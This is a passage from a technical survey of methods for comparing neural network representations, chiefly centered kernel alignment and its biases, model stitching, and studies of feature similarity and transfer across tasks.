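The top of the fraction is $4^2+4^2=32$. Each norm at the bottom is $\sqrt{32}$, so their product is also 32, and CKA is 1.

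Kornblith and colleagues compared similarity measures on ten 10-layer convolutional networks, all trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the layer at the same depth. The match was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, 11.1% with PWCCA, and 9.9% or 15.1% with SVCCA, depending on how they summarised the correlations. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The difference was much smaller for transformers, where all the methods identified layers reasonably well.

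Passing this test doesn't guarantee that CKA measures how much information two networks share. Suppose each network has two units. In both networks, the first unit encodes lighting, with a standard deviation of 3. The second unit has a standard deviation of 1 and encodes facial expression in one network and identity in the other. If the three features are uncorrelated, CKA is $81/82$, or about 0.99, although the networks share only one of their two features.

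CKA can also be close to zero for two networks that have exactly the same features. Suppose A has 100 copies of one feature and one copy of another, while B has one copy of the first and 100 of the second. Both can compute the same output, because the next layer can give each copy of the duplicated feature a hundredth of the weight. But A's arrangement of the images depends almost entirely on the first feature and B's on the second, so their CKA is about 0.02. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that such duplication can make linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero for two networks that compute the same function.

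The next table compares the measures on these small examples.

| Relationship between the networks | Same-numbered units (average $r$) | One-to-one matching (average $r$) | CCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same units in a different order | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums and differences of the same units | 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| The same strong feature, different weak ones | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.99 |
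| The same two features, copied unequally | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to networks trained on different tasks. An emotion network and an identity network might both represent the mouth and the hairline, with the emotion network using more units for the mouth. CKA would then understate how much their features overlap, though it would overstate the overlap if both networks responded mainly to lighting.

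### Similarity inherited from the images

Since even random layers roughly preserve which pictures are alike, two networks can arrange the images similarly because of the images themselves.

In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two effectively random ResNet-18s by adding a large amount of noise to the weights of one trained on ImageNet. At the first layer, the CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks but only 0.95 between the original network and a version trained further on CIFAR-10.

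To correct for this, they calculate a third table of similarities directly from the pixels. If $K$ is a network's table and $K^0$ is the pixel table, the corrected table is

$$dK = K - \hat\alpha K^0,$$

where regression chooses $\hat\alpha$ to make $dK$ as small as possible. They do this for both networks, remove the negative eigenvalues so that CKA can still use the tables, and calculate CKA as before. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72.

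The correction puts the two pairs in the expected order, but the example used only 20 images, and a sample that small can also inflate CKA. The second trained network started from the first one's weights, so the 0.72 partly reflects that initialization.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues avoided the shared start by training 50 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 from scratch. They checked whether each was more similar to the ImageNet network than random networks were to each other. They made the random networks by adding noise to the ImageNet network's weights or by shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, with ordinary CKA, none of the trained networks passed this test against the noisy networks and 28% passed against the shuffled ones. With the corrected version, all of them passed in both cases. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4% passed with either version. The later layers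 may have little in common, or the scores may not be sensitive enough to detect what they share.

Subtracting the pixel table can also correct too much. If both networks learned to preserve something already visible in the pixels, the subtraction removes part of what they share. The corrected score is therefore better for testing whether training added any overlap than for measuring the total overlap.

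### Too few images

CKA doesn't break down as abruptly as CCA when a layer has more units than there are images, but it does drift upwards. For two unrelated layers, each with $p$ independent units of equal variance, its value over $n$ images is approximately

$$\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

Two unrelated layers with 512 independent units each would score about 0.84 with 100 images, 0.34 with 1,000 and 0.05 with 10,000. A convolutional layer with 64 feature maps of 32 by 32 positions produces 65,536 numbers for each image. If all of these were independent, unrelated layers would score 0.98 even with 1,000 images. In real layers, neighbouring positions are strongly correlated, which lowers the score, but it can still be far above zero.

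*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this problem and recommends a debiased version of CKA, which estimates the agreement between the two tables differently. The debiased score ranges from −1 to 1.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more general solution that works with any similarity score. The experimenter shuffles the images for one network, so that its representation of one picture is paired with the other network's representation of a different picture. Repeating this many times shows how high the score can get by chance for layers of that width and that number of images. The calibrated score counts only similarity above that level.

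A shuffled baseline does not correct for the similarity two networks inherit from seeing the same images, because shuffling the images destroys that similarity too. Two untrained networks with random weights would still score far above their shuffled baseline. An experiment therefore needs a baseline from untrained networks as well as one from shuffled images.

### Outliers and dominant directions

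A single unusual image can determine much of a CKA score. For two networks with one unit each, CKA is the square of Pearson's correlation. Suppose the two units are unrelated over 999 images, with a standard deviation of 1, but both have a value of 100 for the thousandth image. Their correlation is then about 0.91 and CKA is about 0.83. Without that image, the correlation and CKA would both be close to zero.

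According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures*, Davari and colleagues showed that one can change a CKA score almost at will by moving a subset of the representations, without changing what the network does. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) builds on that work with a test in which 98% of the points are identical in both sets and the rest have moved, so a reliable score should stay close to 1. The paper proposes measures that use only the order of the similarities, such as which of two images is closer to a third, and proves that the effect of outliers on these measures depends only on the number of outliers.

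Using only the order of the distances also discards information about their size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two representations can rank all the distances between images identically and still differ in CKA, because CKA also depends on size. Both kinds of score are valid measures of similarity.

Strong features outweigh weak ones in CKA because the formula squares the contribution of each direction. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) compares CKA with normalised Bures similarity, which adds the contributions without squaring them. For the two networks that share only the lighting, normalised Bures similarity is 0.90, while CKA is 0.99. The Bures score is still high, but weak features can affect it more.

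In Kornblith and colleagues' networks, different training runs shared about ten directions in the layer before the output, which is also the number of classes in CIFAR-10. If the strongest directions in a late layer mostly encode the classes, CKA mostly compares how networks separate those classes. Weakly encoded information unrelated to the labels could be present in both networks, or in only one, without noticeably changing the score.

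Researchers also use different versions of CKA under the same name. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) found that versions with different kernels, estimators or scoring methods gave different results on the same data. For example, one scoring method gives an angle instead of a similarity, so a CKA of 0.90 becomes 26 degrees.

### A normalisation choice that reversed a result

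Leutenegger found that an untrained network matched V1 better than a trained one, but the finding did not hold up in his follow-up. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026) traces the advantage to how he had prepared the data.

His method, representational similarity analysis (RSA), compared two images by correlating the patterns they produced across all the network's units or all the measured points in the brain. Some units respond more strongly than others to every image, which makes all the patterns look alike. The remaining differences then depend largely on how strongly each image drives this common profile. In V1, that strength follows the image's contrast. The untrained network's correlations depended more on this overall strength than the trained network's did.

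In the original data, the untrained network was ahead by 0.030. Subtracting the average brain pattern of the scanning session reduced its lead to 0.005. Rescaling every network unit to the same average and spread put the trained network ahead by 0.011. Of 28 ways of analysing the same data, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured the trained one, and 14 showed no clear difference.

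Leutenegger then turned to a second collection of brain scans, from eight people. With that collection's standard normalisation, none of 28 analyses favoured the untrained network. He had predicted that its advantage would appear if he left the common profile in, and it did, at 0.116, in all eight people. This is good evidence for his explanation, though it comes from a single researcher's preprint. (He made 88 predictions in advance and reports that 24 of them failed.)

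The trained network's advantage in the lateral occipital complex was more robust. It was positive in all 36 combinations of settings he tried on the original data and clearly above zero in 20. But none of six larger networks trained on ImageNet showed it clearly in all four settings he tried on them.

These experiments compare networks with brains, but researchers who use the same distance to compare two networks face the same choice. The formula for linear CKA requires subtracting each unit's average, but researchers must still choose whether to rescale the units to equal variance. Rescaling would stop a few highly active units from determining the score.

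### Stitching two networks together

All the scores so far describe patterns in the representations. Model stitching tests whether one network can make use of another's representation. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Cut network A after a chosen layer and keep the front part.
2. Cut network B after a chosen layer and keep the end part.
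3. Join them with a small layer that can mix, rescale and shift the feature maps but can't do anything more complicated.
4. Train only the joining layer, keeping both parts frozen.
5. Measure how well the combined network does B's task.

The joining layer can undo a change of order, a rotation or an unequal number of copies, so stitching would succeed in three of the four examples in the table.

The result depends on how the experimenter trains the joining layer. The training target can be either the correct labels or B's own outputs. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider both potentially too forgiving, because the joining layer may exploit quirks of B's later layers to produce the right answer. Direct matching is stricter because it trains the joining layer to reproduce B's own representation at the cut. It can be too strict, since it also penalises differences that B's later layers would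 ignore. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) compares direct matching with training on the task, and scores the combined network relative to B's performance alone.

When the two networks have different tasks, stitching is close to probing. If A recognises emotions and B recognises people, we can train the joining layer to identify people. Success would show that A's front part preserves enough information about identity, in a form that B's later layers can use. As with probing, the experiment needs a control in which A's front part is untrained.

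*Model Alignment Search* (2025) criticises stitching for working in only one direction and for using A's "behavioral null space", the directions in A's representation that do not affect A's own output. Using the null space is a problem when testing whether two networks work in the same way, but it helps when looking for surplus information. For example, the two-unit linear network that did its task perfectly still held an irrelevant input in a direction its output didn't use, and stitching could find that input.

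### Networks that stitch despite using different information

A more serious problem is that stitching can succeed even when the two networks rely on different visual cues. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite experiments by Smith and colleagues (2025), in which networks trained to use different cues for the same task could still be compatible. Smith and colleagues called the resulting high similarity "misleading".

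Suppose every triangle in a set of pictures is red and every square is blue. Network A's front part detects only shape, and network B's end part needs colour. The joining layer can convert "triangle" to "red" and "square" to "blue", so the combined network will get every answer right. But it would get a blue triangle wrong, because the joining layer would still convert "triangle" to "red". Stitching could also succeed because A's front part does contain the colour, even though A never uses it. Accuracy on the original pictures can't distinguish between these two explanations.

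Athanasiadis and colleagues propose a correction that uses artificial images. They start with random noise and adjust the pixels until network A represents the result almost exactly as it represents a real photograph. They do this for every training photograph, train the joining layer on the artificial images, and test the combined network on real photographs.

If A doesn't respond to colour, an artificial image may have the wrong colours even though A represents it almost exactly like the original. B will respond differently to the two images. When B's responses are the training targets, the joining layer learns from targets that don't match the original photographs, so it does worse on the real test images. Training the layer on the correct labels can't reveal this difference between the networks, because B's responses to the artificial images aren't used.

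Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the method with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on ten classes from ImageNet. It revealed differences between networks that ordinary stitching had made look alike. It also showed that networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to an image are less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching experiments had suggested. The researchers acknowledge that there is no objective standard for meaningful similarity, so they judge the method by whether it gives sensible answers in cases where they know what to expect.

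### Choosing a measure

The ReSi benchmark (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) tries to test similarity measures more systematically. It compares 24 measures on 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs (sets of linked items, such as papers that cite each other). The researchers first had to decide what a correct answer would be. Two of the six tests assume that networks that make different predictions should have less similar representations. For the other four, the researchers trained or chose the representations so that some pairs should be more alike than others.

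Two of the tests are especially relevant to comparing networks across tasks. One compares groups of networks trained on the same inputs, some with the true labels and others with some or all of the labels replaced by random ones. Networks that learned the true labels should resemble each other more than they resemble networks that memorised random labels. The other test uses networks trained on data with artificial clues that gave away the correct label with varying reliability. It then compares the networks on test data with random clues. A good measure should group together networks that learned to depend on the clues to the same degree.

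Klabunde and colleagues conclude that the best measure depends on the type of data, the architecture and the purpose of the comparison. This fits the small examples above, where every measure failed at least once. Their benchmark is limited for our question because it uses only the final hidden layer, except in the test that compares layers within one network, and it doesn't include pairs of networks trained on two different meaningful tasks.

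A newer measure, from Khandait and Gerken's *From Layers to Networks* (2026), treats the similarities between images as the probabilities of a random walk from one image to another. Taking several steps of the walk compares broader patterns in how the images are arranged. Combining the walks from several layers also makes it possible to compare whole networks. The paper reports the best results so far in several of the benchmark's language and vision settings. A whole-network score would be less useful for finding where two tasks diverge, because it doesn't identify the layer.

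A single score cannot identify which features two networks share, so Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, split a network's representation into separate visual concepts and illustrate each with the image patches that activate it most. They then train a linear model to predict the strength of each concept from the other network's representation. In one of their examples, both networks represented a sky background, but only one represented the tail of a blue jay well.

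Kondapaneni and colleagues also check whether the differences affect the first network's output. They replace one concept's true values in that network with the values predicted from the second, then measure how much the output changes. For an emotion network and an identity network, this could show whether a high overall score came from the outline of the face or from details that distinguish people.

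### A protocol for comparing two tasks

The following steps would avoid most of these problems when comparing, say, an emotion network and an identity network of the same architecture.

1. Choose images that neither network trained on and that have labels for both tasks. Balance them so that every person shows every expression equally often. Use many more images than the layer has units, remove or separately report extreme outliers, and repeat the comparison on a second collection. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that the training objective strongly influences whether similarities on one dataset hold on another, with architecture and size mattering less.

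2. Train at least five networks for each task, all from different random weights. This gives 25 pairs of networks with different tasks and 10 pairs for each task by itself. If some networks do share a starting point, report them separately.

3. Make the same measurements on five untrained networks of the same architecture and on the raw pixels. Shuffle the images to find the chance level for each layer.

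4. Use debiased linear CKA, stating how you normalised the units and whether you averaged each feature map over its positions. Add a measure that gives more weight to weak directions, such as CCA on a limited number of principal components. Stitch the networks in both directions, and train probes for the particular features you care about.

5. Compare the score for different tasks with the scores for the same task and for untrained networks. Suppose that CKA at one layer is 0.70 between tasks, 0.85 within each task and 0.65 between untrained networks. Most of the 0.70 could then come from the images and the architecture. But training may also have replaced some of that inherited similarity with learned similarity, so 0.05 is not a reliable estimate of what the tasks have in common. Repeating the calculation with the pixel similarities removed would help to separate the two.

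## What do layer-by-layer comparisons across tasks show?

The published comparisons seem to contradict one another. In some, networks trained on different tasks have very similar early layers. In another, a network trained to recognise shapes is more similar to an untrained network than to one trained to recognise colours. None of these experiments has every control in the protocol above, so we have to check which layers, tasks and baselines each one used.

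### Photographs and faces

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 with ten trained on CIFAR-100, using the test images of both datasets. CKA was high between the two groups in the early layers but not in the later ones. Similarity to untrained networks was much lower, so Kornblith and colleagues concluded that the shared early representations require training.

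The two tasks are hardly unrelated, since both involve naming the object in a small photograph. The untrained comparison also leaves something open. A low score between a trained and an untrained network means that training changed the layer, but two untrained networks might still be very similar to each other, as Cui and colleagues' random networks were. (Kornblith and colleagues did compare untrained networks with each other, but separately, in an 18-layer network.)

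Song and Shmatikov applied the same measure to tasks with less in common. At several points during training, they compared networks trained to predict gender with networks trained to predict race on UTKFace and identity on FaceScrub. On both datasets, the low layers of the two networks became very similar very early in training. The low layers of one network had little in common with the high layers of the other. On FaceScrub, even the high layers were similar to each other.

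Song and Shmatikov report no untrained baseline for these pairs. One would be especially useful because the similarity appears almost at once, as we would expect if it came from the images and the architecture, although simple filters can also develop quickly. They did compare each gender network with its own random starting point. A network trained on the faces of 50 people stayed closer to its starting point than one trained on the same number of images of 500 people. More varied faces therefore changed the layers more, but this doesn't show whether the changes made gender and identity networks more alike.

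The similarity in FaceScrub's high layers may have a simple cause. An identity network that names people correctly also separates men from women. A race network has no such need. For uncorrelated features with variances $a_i$ in one network and $b_i$ in the other, linear CKA reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}.$$

Suppose the last hidden layer of the gender network holds only gender, and the 64 units of the identity network hold gender and 63 other features. If all 64 features have the same variance, CKA is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or about 0.13. If gender has three times the standard deviation of the others, CKA is $9/\sqrt{81+63}$, or 0.75. A high score could therefore come from gender alone. The identity probe is better evidence that the gender network held information about people beyond gender.

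Ghorbel and colleagues found positive correlations between emotion and face networks in layers 5 and 11 of ResNet-9 and layers 2 and 4 of MobileNet. Because the comparison had neither matched units nor an untrained control, these correlations add little to the CKA results.

### Shapes, colours and textures

Hermann and Lampinen compared the networks they had trained on the Trifeature pictures, where shape, colour and texture vary independently. They compared only upper layers: the last convolutional layer of AlexNet and the two fully connected layers after it, and the last convolutional stage of ResNet-50 before and after pooling. They used RSA, which correlates the differences between pictures in one network with those in another, with ten pictures for each combination of features.

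| Pair of networks | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both trained on shape | 0.624 | 0.615–0.632 |
| Both untrained | 0.619 | 0.542–0.702 |
| Both trained on texture | 0.408 | 0.394–0.420 |

Two networks trained on shape were about as similar to each other as two untrained networks were, though they shared a different arrangement of the pictures after training. Networks trained on different features were less similar to each other than to untrained networks. The Navon letters gave broadly similar results, and the task affected similarity much more than the architecture or the choice of upper layer did.

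This can happen even if training removes nothing. Suppose that an untrained layer holds shape and colour, each with a variance of 1. Training on shape raises the variance of shape to 4, and training on colour does the same for colour. The formula gives a CKA of

$$\frac{4\cdot1+1\cdot4}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{17}}\approx0.47$$

between the two trained networks, but

$$\frac{4\cdot1+1\cdot1}{\sqrt{17}\,\sqrt{2}}\approx0.86$$

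between either of them and the untrained one. The untrained network lies between the other two because it favours neither feature. If each trained network also halved the variance of the feature it didn't need, their similarity to each other would fall to 0.25.

The result reverses if both tasks need the same feature. Suppose a layer also detects edges, again with a variance of 1, and training on either task raises the variance of the edge feature to 4 but leaves the other features unchanged. The trained networks then have a CKA of 1 with each other and 0.82 with the untrained network.

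### Why the results differ

| Source | Tasks | Layers | Measure | Untrained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kornblith and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Early and late | Linear CKA | Trained against untrained |
| Song and Shmatikov | Gender and race; gender and identity | All five | Linear CKA | None across tasks |
| Ghorbel and colleagues | Emotion and face recognition | Two in each architecture | Correlation of same-numbered feature maps | None |
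| Hermann and Lampinen | Shape, colour and texture | Upper layers only | Correlation of differences between pictures | Trained against untrained, and untrained pairs |

The choice of measure is probably not the main reason. Hermann and Lampinen found a similar pattern when they repeated their analysis with CKA on the networks that took lists of zeros and ones, though they don't report the same check for the image networks. The example above also produces both results with CKA alone, so a difference in measures isn't needed to explain them.

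The similarity between representations learned for different tasks varies with layer depth. Both studies of object and feature recognition found that these representations diverged in the upper layers. Kornblith and colleagues found the strongest similarity in earlier layers, which Hermann and Lampinen did not test, so the results don't contradict each other about any particular layer.

The tasks matter too. Colour is useless for naming a Trifeature shape, so networks trained on shape and colour probably strengthen different features. Recognising objects in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs probably requires many of the same features. Depth and task together seem the most likely explanation, but no experiment here separates their effects. Comparing the early layers of the Trifeature networks with each other and with those of untrained networks would help. If the trained layers resembled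 each other more than they resembled the untrained ones, depth would be the main reason. Otherwise, the main reason would be the tasks or the artificial pictures.

(Starting weights are a smaller complication. Hermann and Lampinen fixed them across experiments, so some of the similarity between trained and untrained networks may come from comparing a network with its own start. But networks trained on different features may have shared a start as well.)

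A low score is also weak evidence that two networks hold different information. In an example from Hermann and Lampinen, two tiny networks solve the same task but arrange their inputs very differently. The task is to report whether exactly one of two switches is on. One network has a unit that responds when both switches are on and another that responds when at least one is. The other network has a separate unit for each of the two combinations in which exactly one switch is on.

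The first network represents "left only" and "right only" identically and puts "neither" and "both" furthest apart. The second does the reverse. Both networks give the right answer every time, but the straight-line distances between the four inputs' representations in one network have a correlation of about −0.79 with those in the other.

High scores can hide differences for a related reason. Hermann and Lampinen trained one network to report both the easy and the hard feature of the lists, and another to report only the easy one. The two networks scored as very similar because the easy feature dominated the score, even though the first network also represented the hard one.

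### Cities known only by their codes

Some of the similarity among these image networks could come from the pixels themselves. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, avoided this problem by keeping the shared information out of the input. The "world" was a list of 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city appeared only as a code, such as c_0865, and small transformers learned to answer geometric questions about two or more cities without ever receiving their coordinates.

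Park used seven tasks, including distances, angles, triangle areas and whether two line segments cross, and first trained networks on one task each. A linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from most of these networks, but the arrangement of the cities looked very different across tasks. Training on distance produced thread-like structures, training on angle produced a curved sheet, and training on compass direction produced scattered clusters.

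At layer 5, CKA varied considerably even between networks trained on the same task from different random starts. Networks trained on the distance task were still noticeably different from the others, for no obvious reason.

Training on more tasks made the networks more alike, even when they had no task in common. With two tasks each, such networks reached an average CKA of about 0.85 in layers 4 to 6. A third task added little in those layers but still raised the score in layer 3.

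A network trained only on crossing line segments never learned its task, and its CKA with the other single-task networks was close to zero. This failure serves as a control, showing that the architecture and the city codes don't produce high similarity by themselves. Networks did learn crossing when it was paired with any other task, perhaps because the other task taught them where the cities were.

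Park connects these results to the multitask scaling hypothesis, which holds that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. A network that only has to compute angles can arrange cities in any way that preserves the information needed to compute them. Adding triangle areas as a second task rules out some of those arrangements, and a different pair of tasks may rule out many of the same ones.

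Single-task networks were about as accurate on their own tasks, and their representations had mostly stopped changing after the first 15% of training. Park therefore attributes the convergence to the variety of tasks rather than to better performance or unfinished training. The experiments used small networks with one architecture, an artificial dataset, and three random starts for each combination.

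Image networks trained on different tasks are most similar in their early layers, whereas the networks here are most similar in deeper layers. This is probably because edges are already present in the pixels and detecting them helps with almost any visual task, while a city code contains no geography. The first layers have to combine the code's characters and retrieve what the network learned about that city in training before the network has a location, which all seven tasks need.

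On this explanation, networks are most alike at the depth where they represent what their tasks have in common. One could test this by giving the same networks coordinates instead of codes, which should move the strongest agreement to earlier layers. The agreement would also not be evidence that the networks learn more than their tasks require. As with Othello-GPT's board, learning the map helps with the tasks even though no label contains it.

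Park trained a network on all seven tasks and then introduced 100 invented cities, mostly through examples of one task. Examples about angles also improved the network's answers about the new cities on the other tasks, but examples about distances helped only with distances. How much examples of one task helped with another correlated weakly with the CKA between separate networks trained on each task alone. This is surprising because the network that learned the new cities had been trained on all the tasks together. Park doesn't claim that raising the CKA would improve the result.

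### What 162 vision models have in common

A CKA of 0.85 doesn't identify what two networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for recurring properties in 162 models. They used 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object and took each model's representation from the layer before its output. For each model, they calculated a table $S$ of the similarities between all pairs of photographs, then looked for a simpler table $W$ that could reproduce it:

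$$\min_{W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\,\|S-WW^\top\|_F^2.$$

$W$ has a row for each photograph and 50 columns, and none of its entries are negative. Each column is a dimension on which photographs can score high or low. One column might have high values for pictures of food, and another for pictures of anything with a certain texture.

They then matched the dimensions of each pair of models one-to-one, choosing the matches that agreed best, and averaged each dimension's agreement over all the other models. They shuffled the photographs to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance, and corrected the averages for it to get a universality score. A score near 1 would mean that a dimension recurred in every model, and a score near 0 that it recurred no more than by chance.

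The dimensions' universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimension fell well short of that practical maximum. People who looked at the 64 photographs that scored highest on each dimension could find no common property for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal ones. About 80% of the most universal dimensions involved a shared object or concept, sometimes together with a similar appearance.

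Random noise, raw pixels and untrained networks all had universality scores close to the minimum. This is good evidence that the dimensions recurring across trained models come from training rather than from brightness or layout in the photographs. But universality is measured against a set of models that were almost all trained, so an untrained network's low score means only that its dimensions rarely recur in trained models.

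The training task seems to have mattered considerably. The best comparison uses 25 networks from the Taskonomy project, which had the same architecture (ResNet-50) and training images but were trained on different visual tasks. Networks trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, followed by those trained on 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. Among individual tasks, object classification scored highest and removing noise from images scored lowest. After Mahner and colleagues excluded two task types with only one network each, task type accounted for about 60% of the variation in scores.

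All these networks still scored low, with averages for the different types between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full collection. Mahner and colleagues found no reliable effect of architecture, number of weights, accuracy on ImageNet or a larger version of ImageNet, and concluded that no single design choice explains universality. The evidence supports that conclusion better for architecture than for the training task.

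The choice of models may exaggerate the advantage of object recognition. At least 64 of the 162 models were trained to name the objects in ImageNet, so a dimension for animals has far more possible counterparts than a dimension for surface angles. Recalculating the scores with equal numbers of models for each kind of task would show how much of the advantage remains.

The low Taskonomy scores matter for surplus features because a gender classifier also has a narrow task. Mahner and colleagues found that a model trained only on faces scored 0.056, while similar models trained on varied object images scored 0.102 to 0.106. We therefore can't assume that a narrowly trained network contains the dimensions that general-purpose vision models share.

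These results also help explain how late layers can share concepts and still differ overall. Less universal dimensions contributed about as much to a model's table of similarities as universal ones. A measure such as CKA combines both kinds, so it could give a low score to two networks that both group animals together and food together.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that such similarities are part of a general trend. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when their architectures, objectives and training data differ. The hypothesis also covers networks trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Huh and colleagues propose the multitask scaling hypothesis as one explanation.

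The results from Park's cities support that explanation in a simple case, but not the whole hypothesis, which would require convergence across architectures and kinds of data. The universal dimensions give some support to a broader version. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the monkey visual cortex ($r=0.74$) and human judgements of object similarity ($r=0.76$). Both correlations remained after Mahner and colleagues controlled for how strongly each model grouped photographs by object category. We would expect this if brains and networks had adapted to the same visual world. But model size did not predict universality, so the study does not support the idea that making vision models larger makes them more alike.

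Mahner and colleagues summarise three criticisms from 2025 and 2026, one of which is that wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores without having more in common. Critics corrected for this in 2026 and found that the remaining similarity was mainly in which inputs the networks place close together, and much less in how they arrange the inputs overall. This is a weaker form of convergence, but it could still matter for a method that classifies an image by its nearest reference.

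Kumar and colleagues also objected in 2025 that networks can behave similarly while representing things very differently inside. The two networks with the switches are a small example. Park's single-task networks give a different reason for caution, since a probe could recover much the same map from arrangements that differed greatly in other directions.

The remaining objection, argued by Tjandrasuwita and colleagues in 2025, is that networks for different kinds of data become aligned only when the data share enough information. A photograph and its caption often describe the same objects, and all seven city tasks depend on the same coordinates. Heartbeat recordings and spoken digits have far less in common, so this view gives little reason to expect even very large networks trained on them to converge.

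## How closely related must two tasks be for features to be reused?

Mohamud and Brink measured transfer while varying the relation between Alice's task and Bob's. Transfer directly tests whether one network's features are useful for the other's task, which a low similarity score doesn't rule out.

### Correlated features in a very small network

The smallest experiment has two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with correlation α. Alice's label depends only on $x_1$ and Bob's only on $x_2$. Alice's network computes the sum $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ to predict her label. Bob keeps her two weights and can adjust only one number, which multiplies the sum.

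When α is 0, Alice's trained weights are proportional to [1, 0]. They approach [1, 1] as α approaches 1, and [1, −1] as α approaches −1. Mohamud and Brink conclude that Alice learns a weight useful for Bob simply because his feature is correlated with hers.

That weight results from both the correlation and a training penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Alice's label depends only on $x_1$, so with plenty of data [1, 0] predicts it best at any correlation short of 1 or −1. But when $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give nearly the same output as weights of 1 and 0, with half the penalty.

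Bob can do well even if Alice puts no weight on his feature. If both numbers follow a bell curve around zero, they have the same sign with probability

$$\frac12+\frac{\arcsin\alpha}{\pi},$$

which is about 80% when α is 0.8. With a negative correlation, Alice's unchanged network does worse than guessing on Bob's task, but he can fix that by making his multiplier negative.

Mohamud and Brink then gave Alice and Bob $k$ features each, with each label depending on the sum of its owner's features. When every feature had a weak positive correlation with every other, Bob could still rely on Alice's network as long as there were enough features. If all the correlations equal α, the correlation between the two sums is

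$$\frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}.$$

For α = 0.1, the correlation between the two sums is 0.10 with one feature each, 0.53 with ten and 0.92 with a hundred. The sums then have the same sign 53%, 68% and 87% of the time. Each feature's individual variation averages out, while the part that all the features share adds up. So with a hundred features, the two tasks are closely related and Alice's and Bob's labels usually agree, even though the individual features are only weakly related. In another version, each of Alice's features is correlated with only one of Bob's, and the correlation between the sums stays at α however many features there are.

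### Two digits side by side

The experiments on paired-digit images test the same idea in larger networks. Here β is the correlation between Alice's labels for the left digit and Bob's labels for the right digit. Each digit is either handwritten or a photographed house number, which gives four combinations.

Mohamud and Brink used two architectures. The fully connected network flattens a picture into 6,144 numbers and passes them through hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. The convolutional network has six convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of the same sizes.

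When Bob retrained only the output layer, his accuracy rose with β in both architectures. Much of that rise requires no information about his digit, because the two digits have the same label with probability β + (1 − β)/10. If Alice's network were always correct, Bob could copy its answers and score 55% at β = 0.5 and 91% at β = 0.9. Only accuracy above those levels would show that Alice's network contained information about the right-hand digit.

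Retraining earlier layers as well improved Bob's accuracy, especially at low β. Mohamud and Brink conjecture that engineers could therefore infer that two tasks are weakly correlated if performance drops sharply when only the later layers are retrained. But a poor score may just mean that the task is hard. In their experiments, Bob's accuracy at β = 0 depended heavily on which digits he had to read.

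### Why Bob beats guessing at zero correlation

At β = 0, copying Alice's answers would give Bob 10% accuracy. Mohamud and Brink expected Bob to do no better than that, because Alice's network discards an uncorrelated feature in the two-feature model. But Bob did much better on handwritten digits, even though Alice's convolutional network almost completely ignored the right half of the picture, according to integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to an output.

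One explanation is that the network still has some of its random starting weights, like the linear network that kept an irrelevant input in an unused direction. With Mohamud and Brink's settings, weight decay would shrink an unused weight by only about 2% over Alice's whole training.

They tested this in the fully connected network by setting Alice's weights on Bob's half of the picture to zero before training.

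| Alice's digits | Bob's digits | Alice's accuracy, random start | Alice's accuracy, zero start | Bob's accuracy, zero start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | Handwritten | 97.76% | 98.13% | about 49% |
| Handwritten | House numbers | 97.85% | 97.99% | about 20% |
| House numbers | Handwritten | 77.74% | 79.43% | about 69% |
| House numbers | House numbers | 78.89% | 79.99% | about 19% |

Alice did slightly better in all four cases, which suggests that the random weights on Bob's half had been interfering a little with her answers. But Bob did about as well as with a random start, so leftover starting weights can't be the whole explanation.

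Mohamud and Brink point to Alice's optimiser, which updates the weights after every batch of 256 pictures. In any one batch, her network's errors correlate by chance with some of the pixels on Bob's side, so the weights there drift randomly away from zero. Alice's network therefore probably ends up with a faint random projection of Bob's digit, which his output layer can amplify. This would also explain why Bob does better on handwritten digits, since they are easier to tell apart by their pixels.

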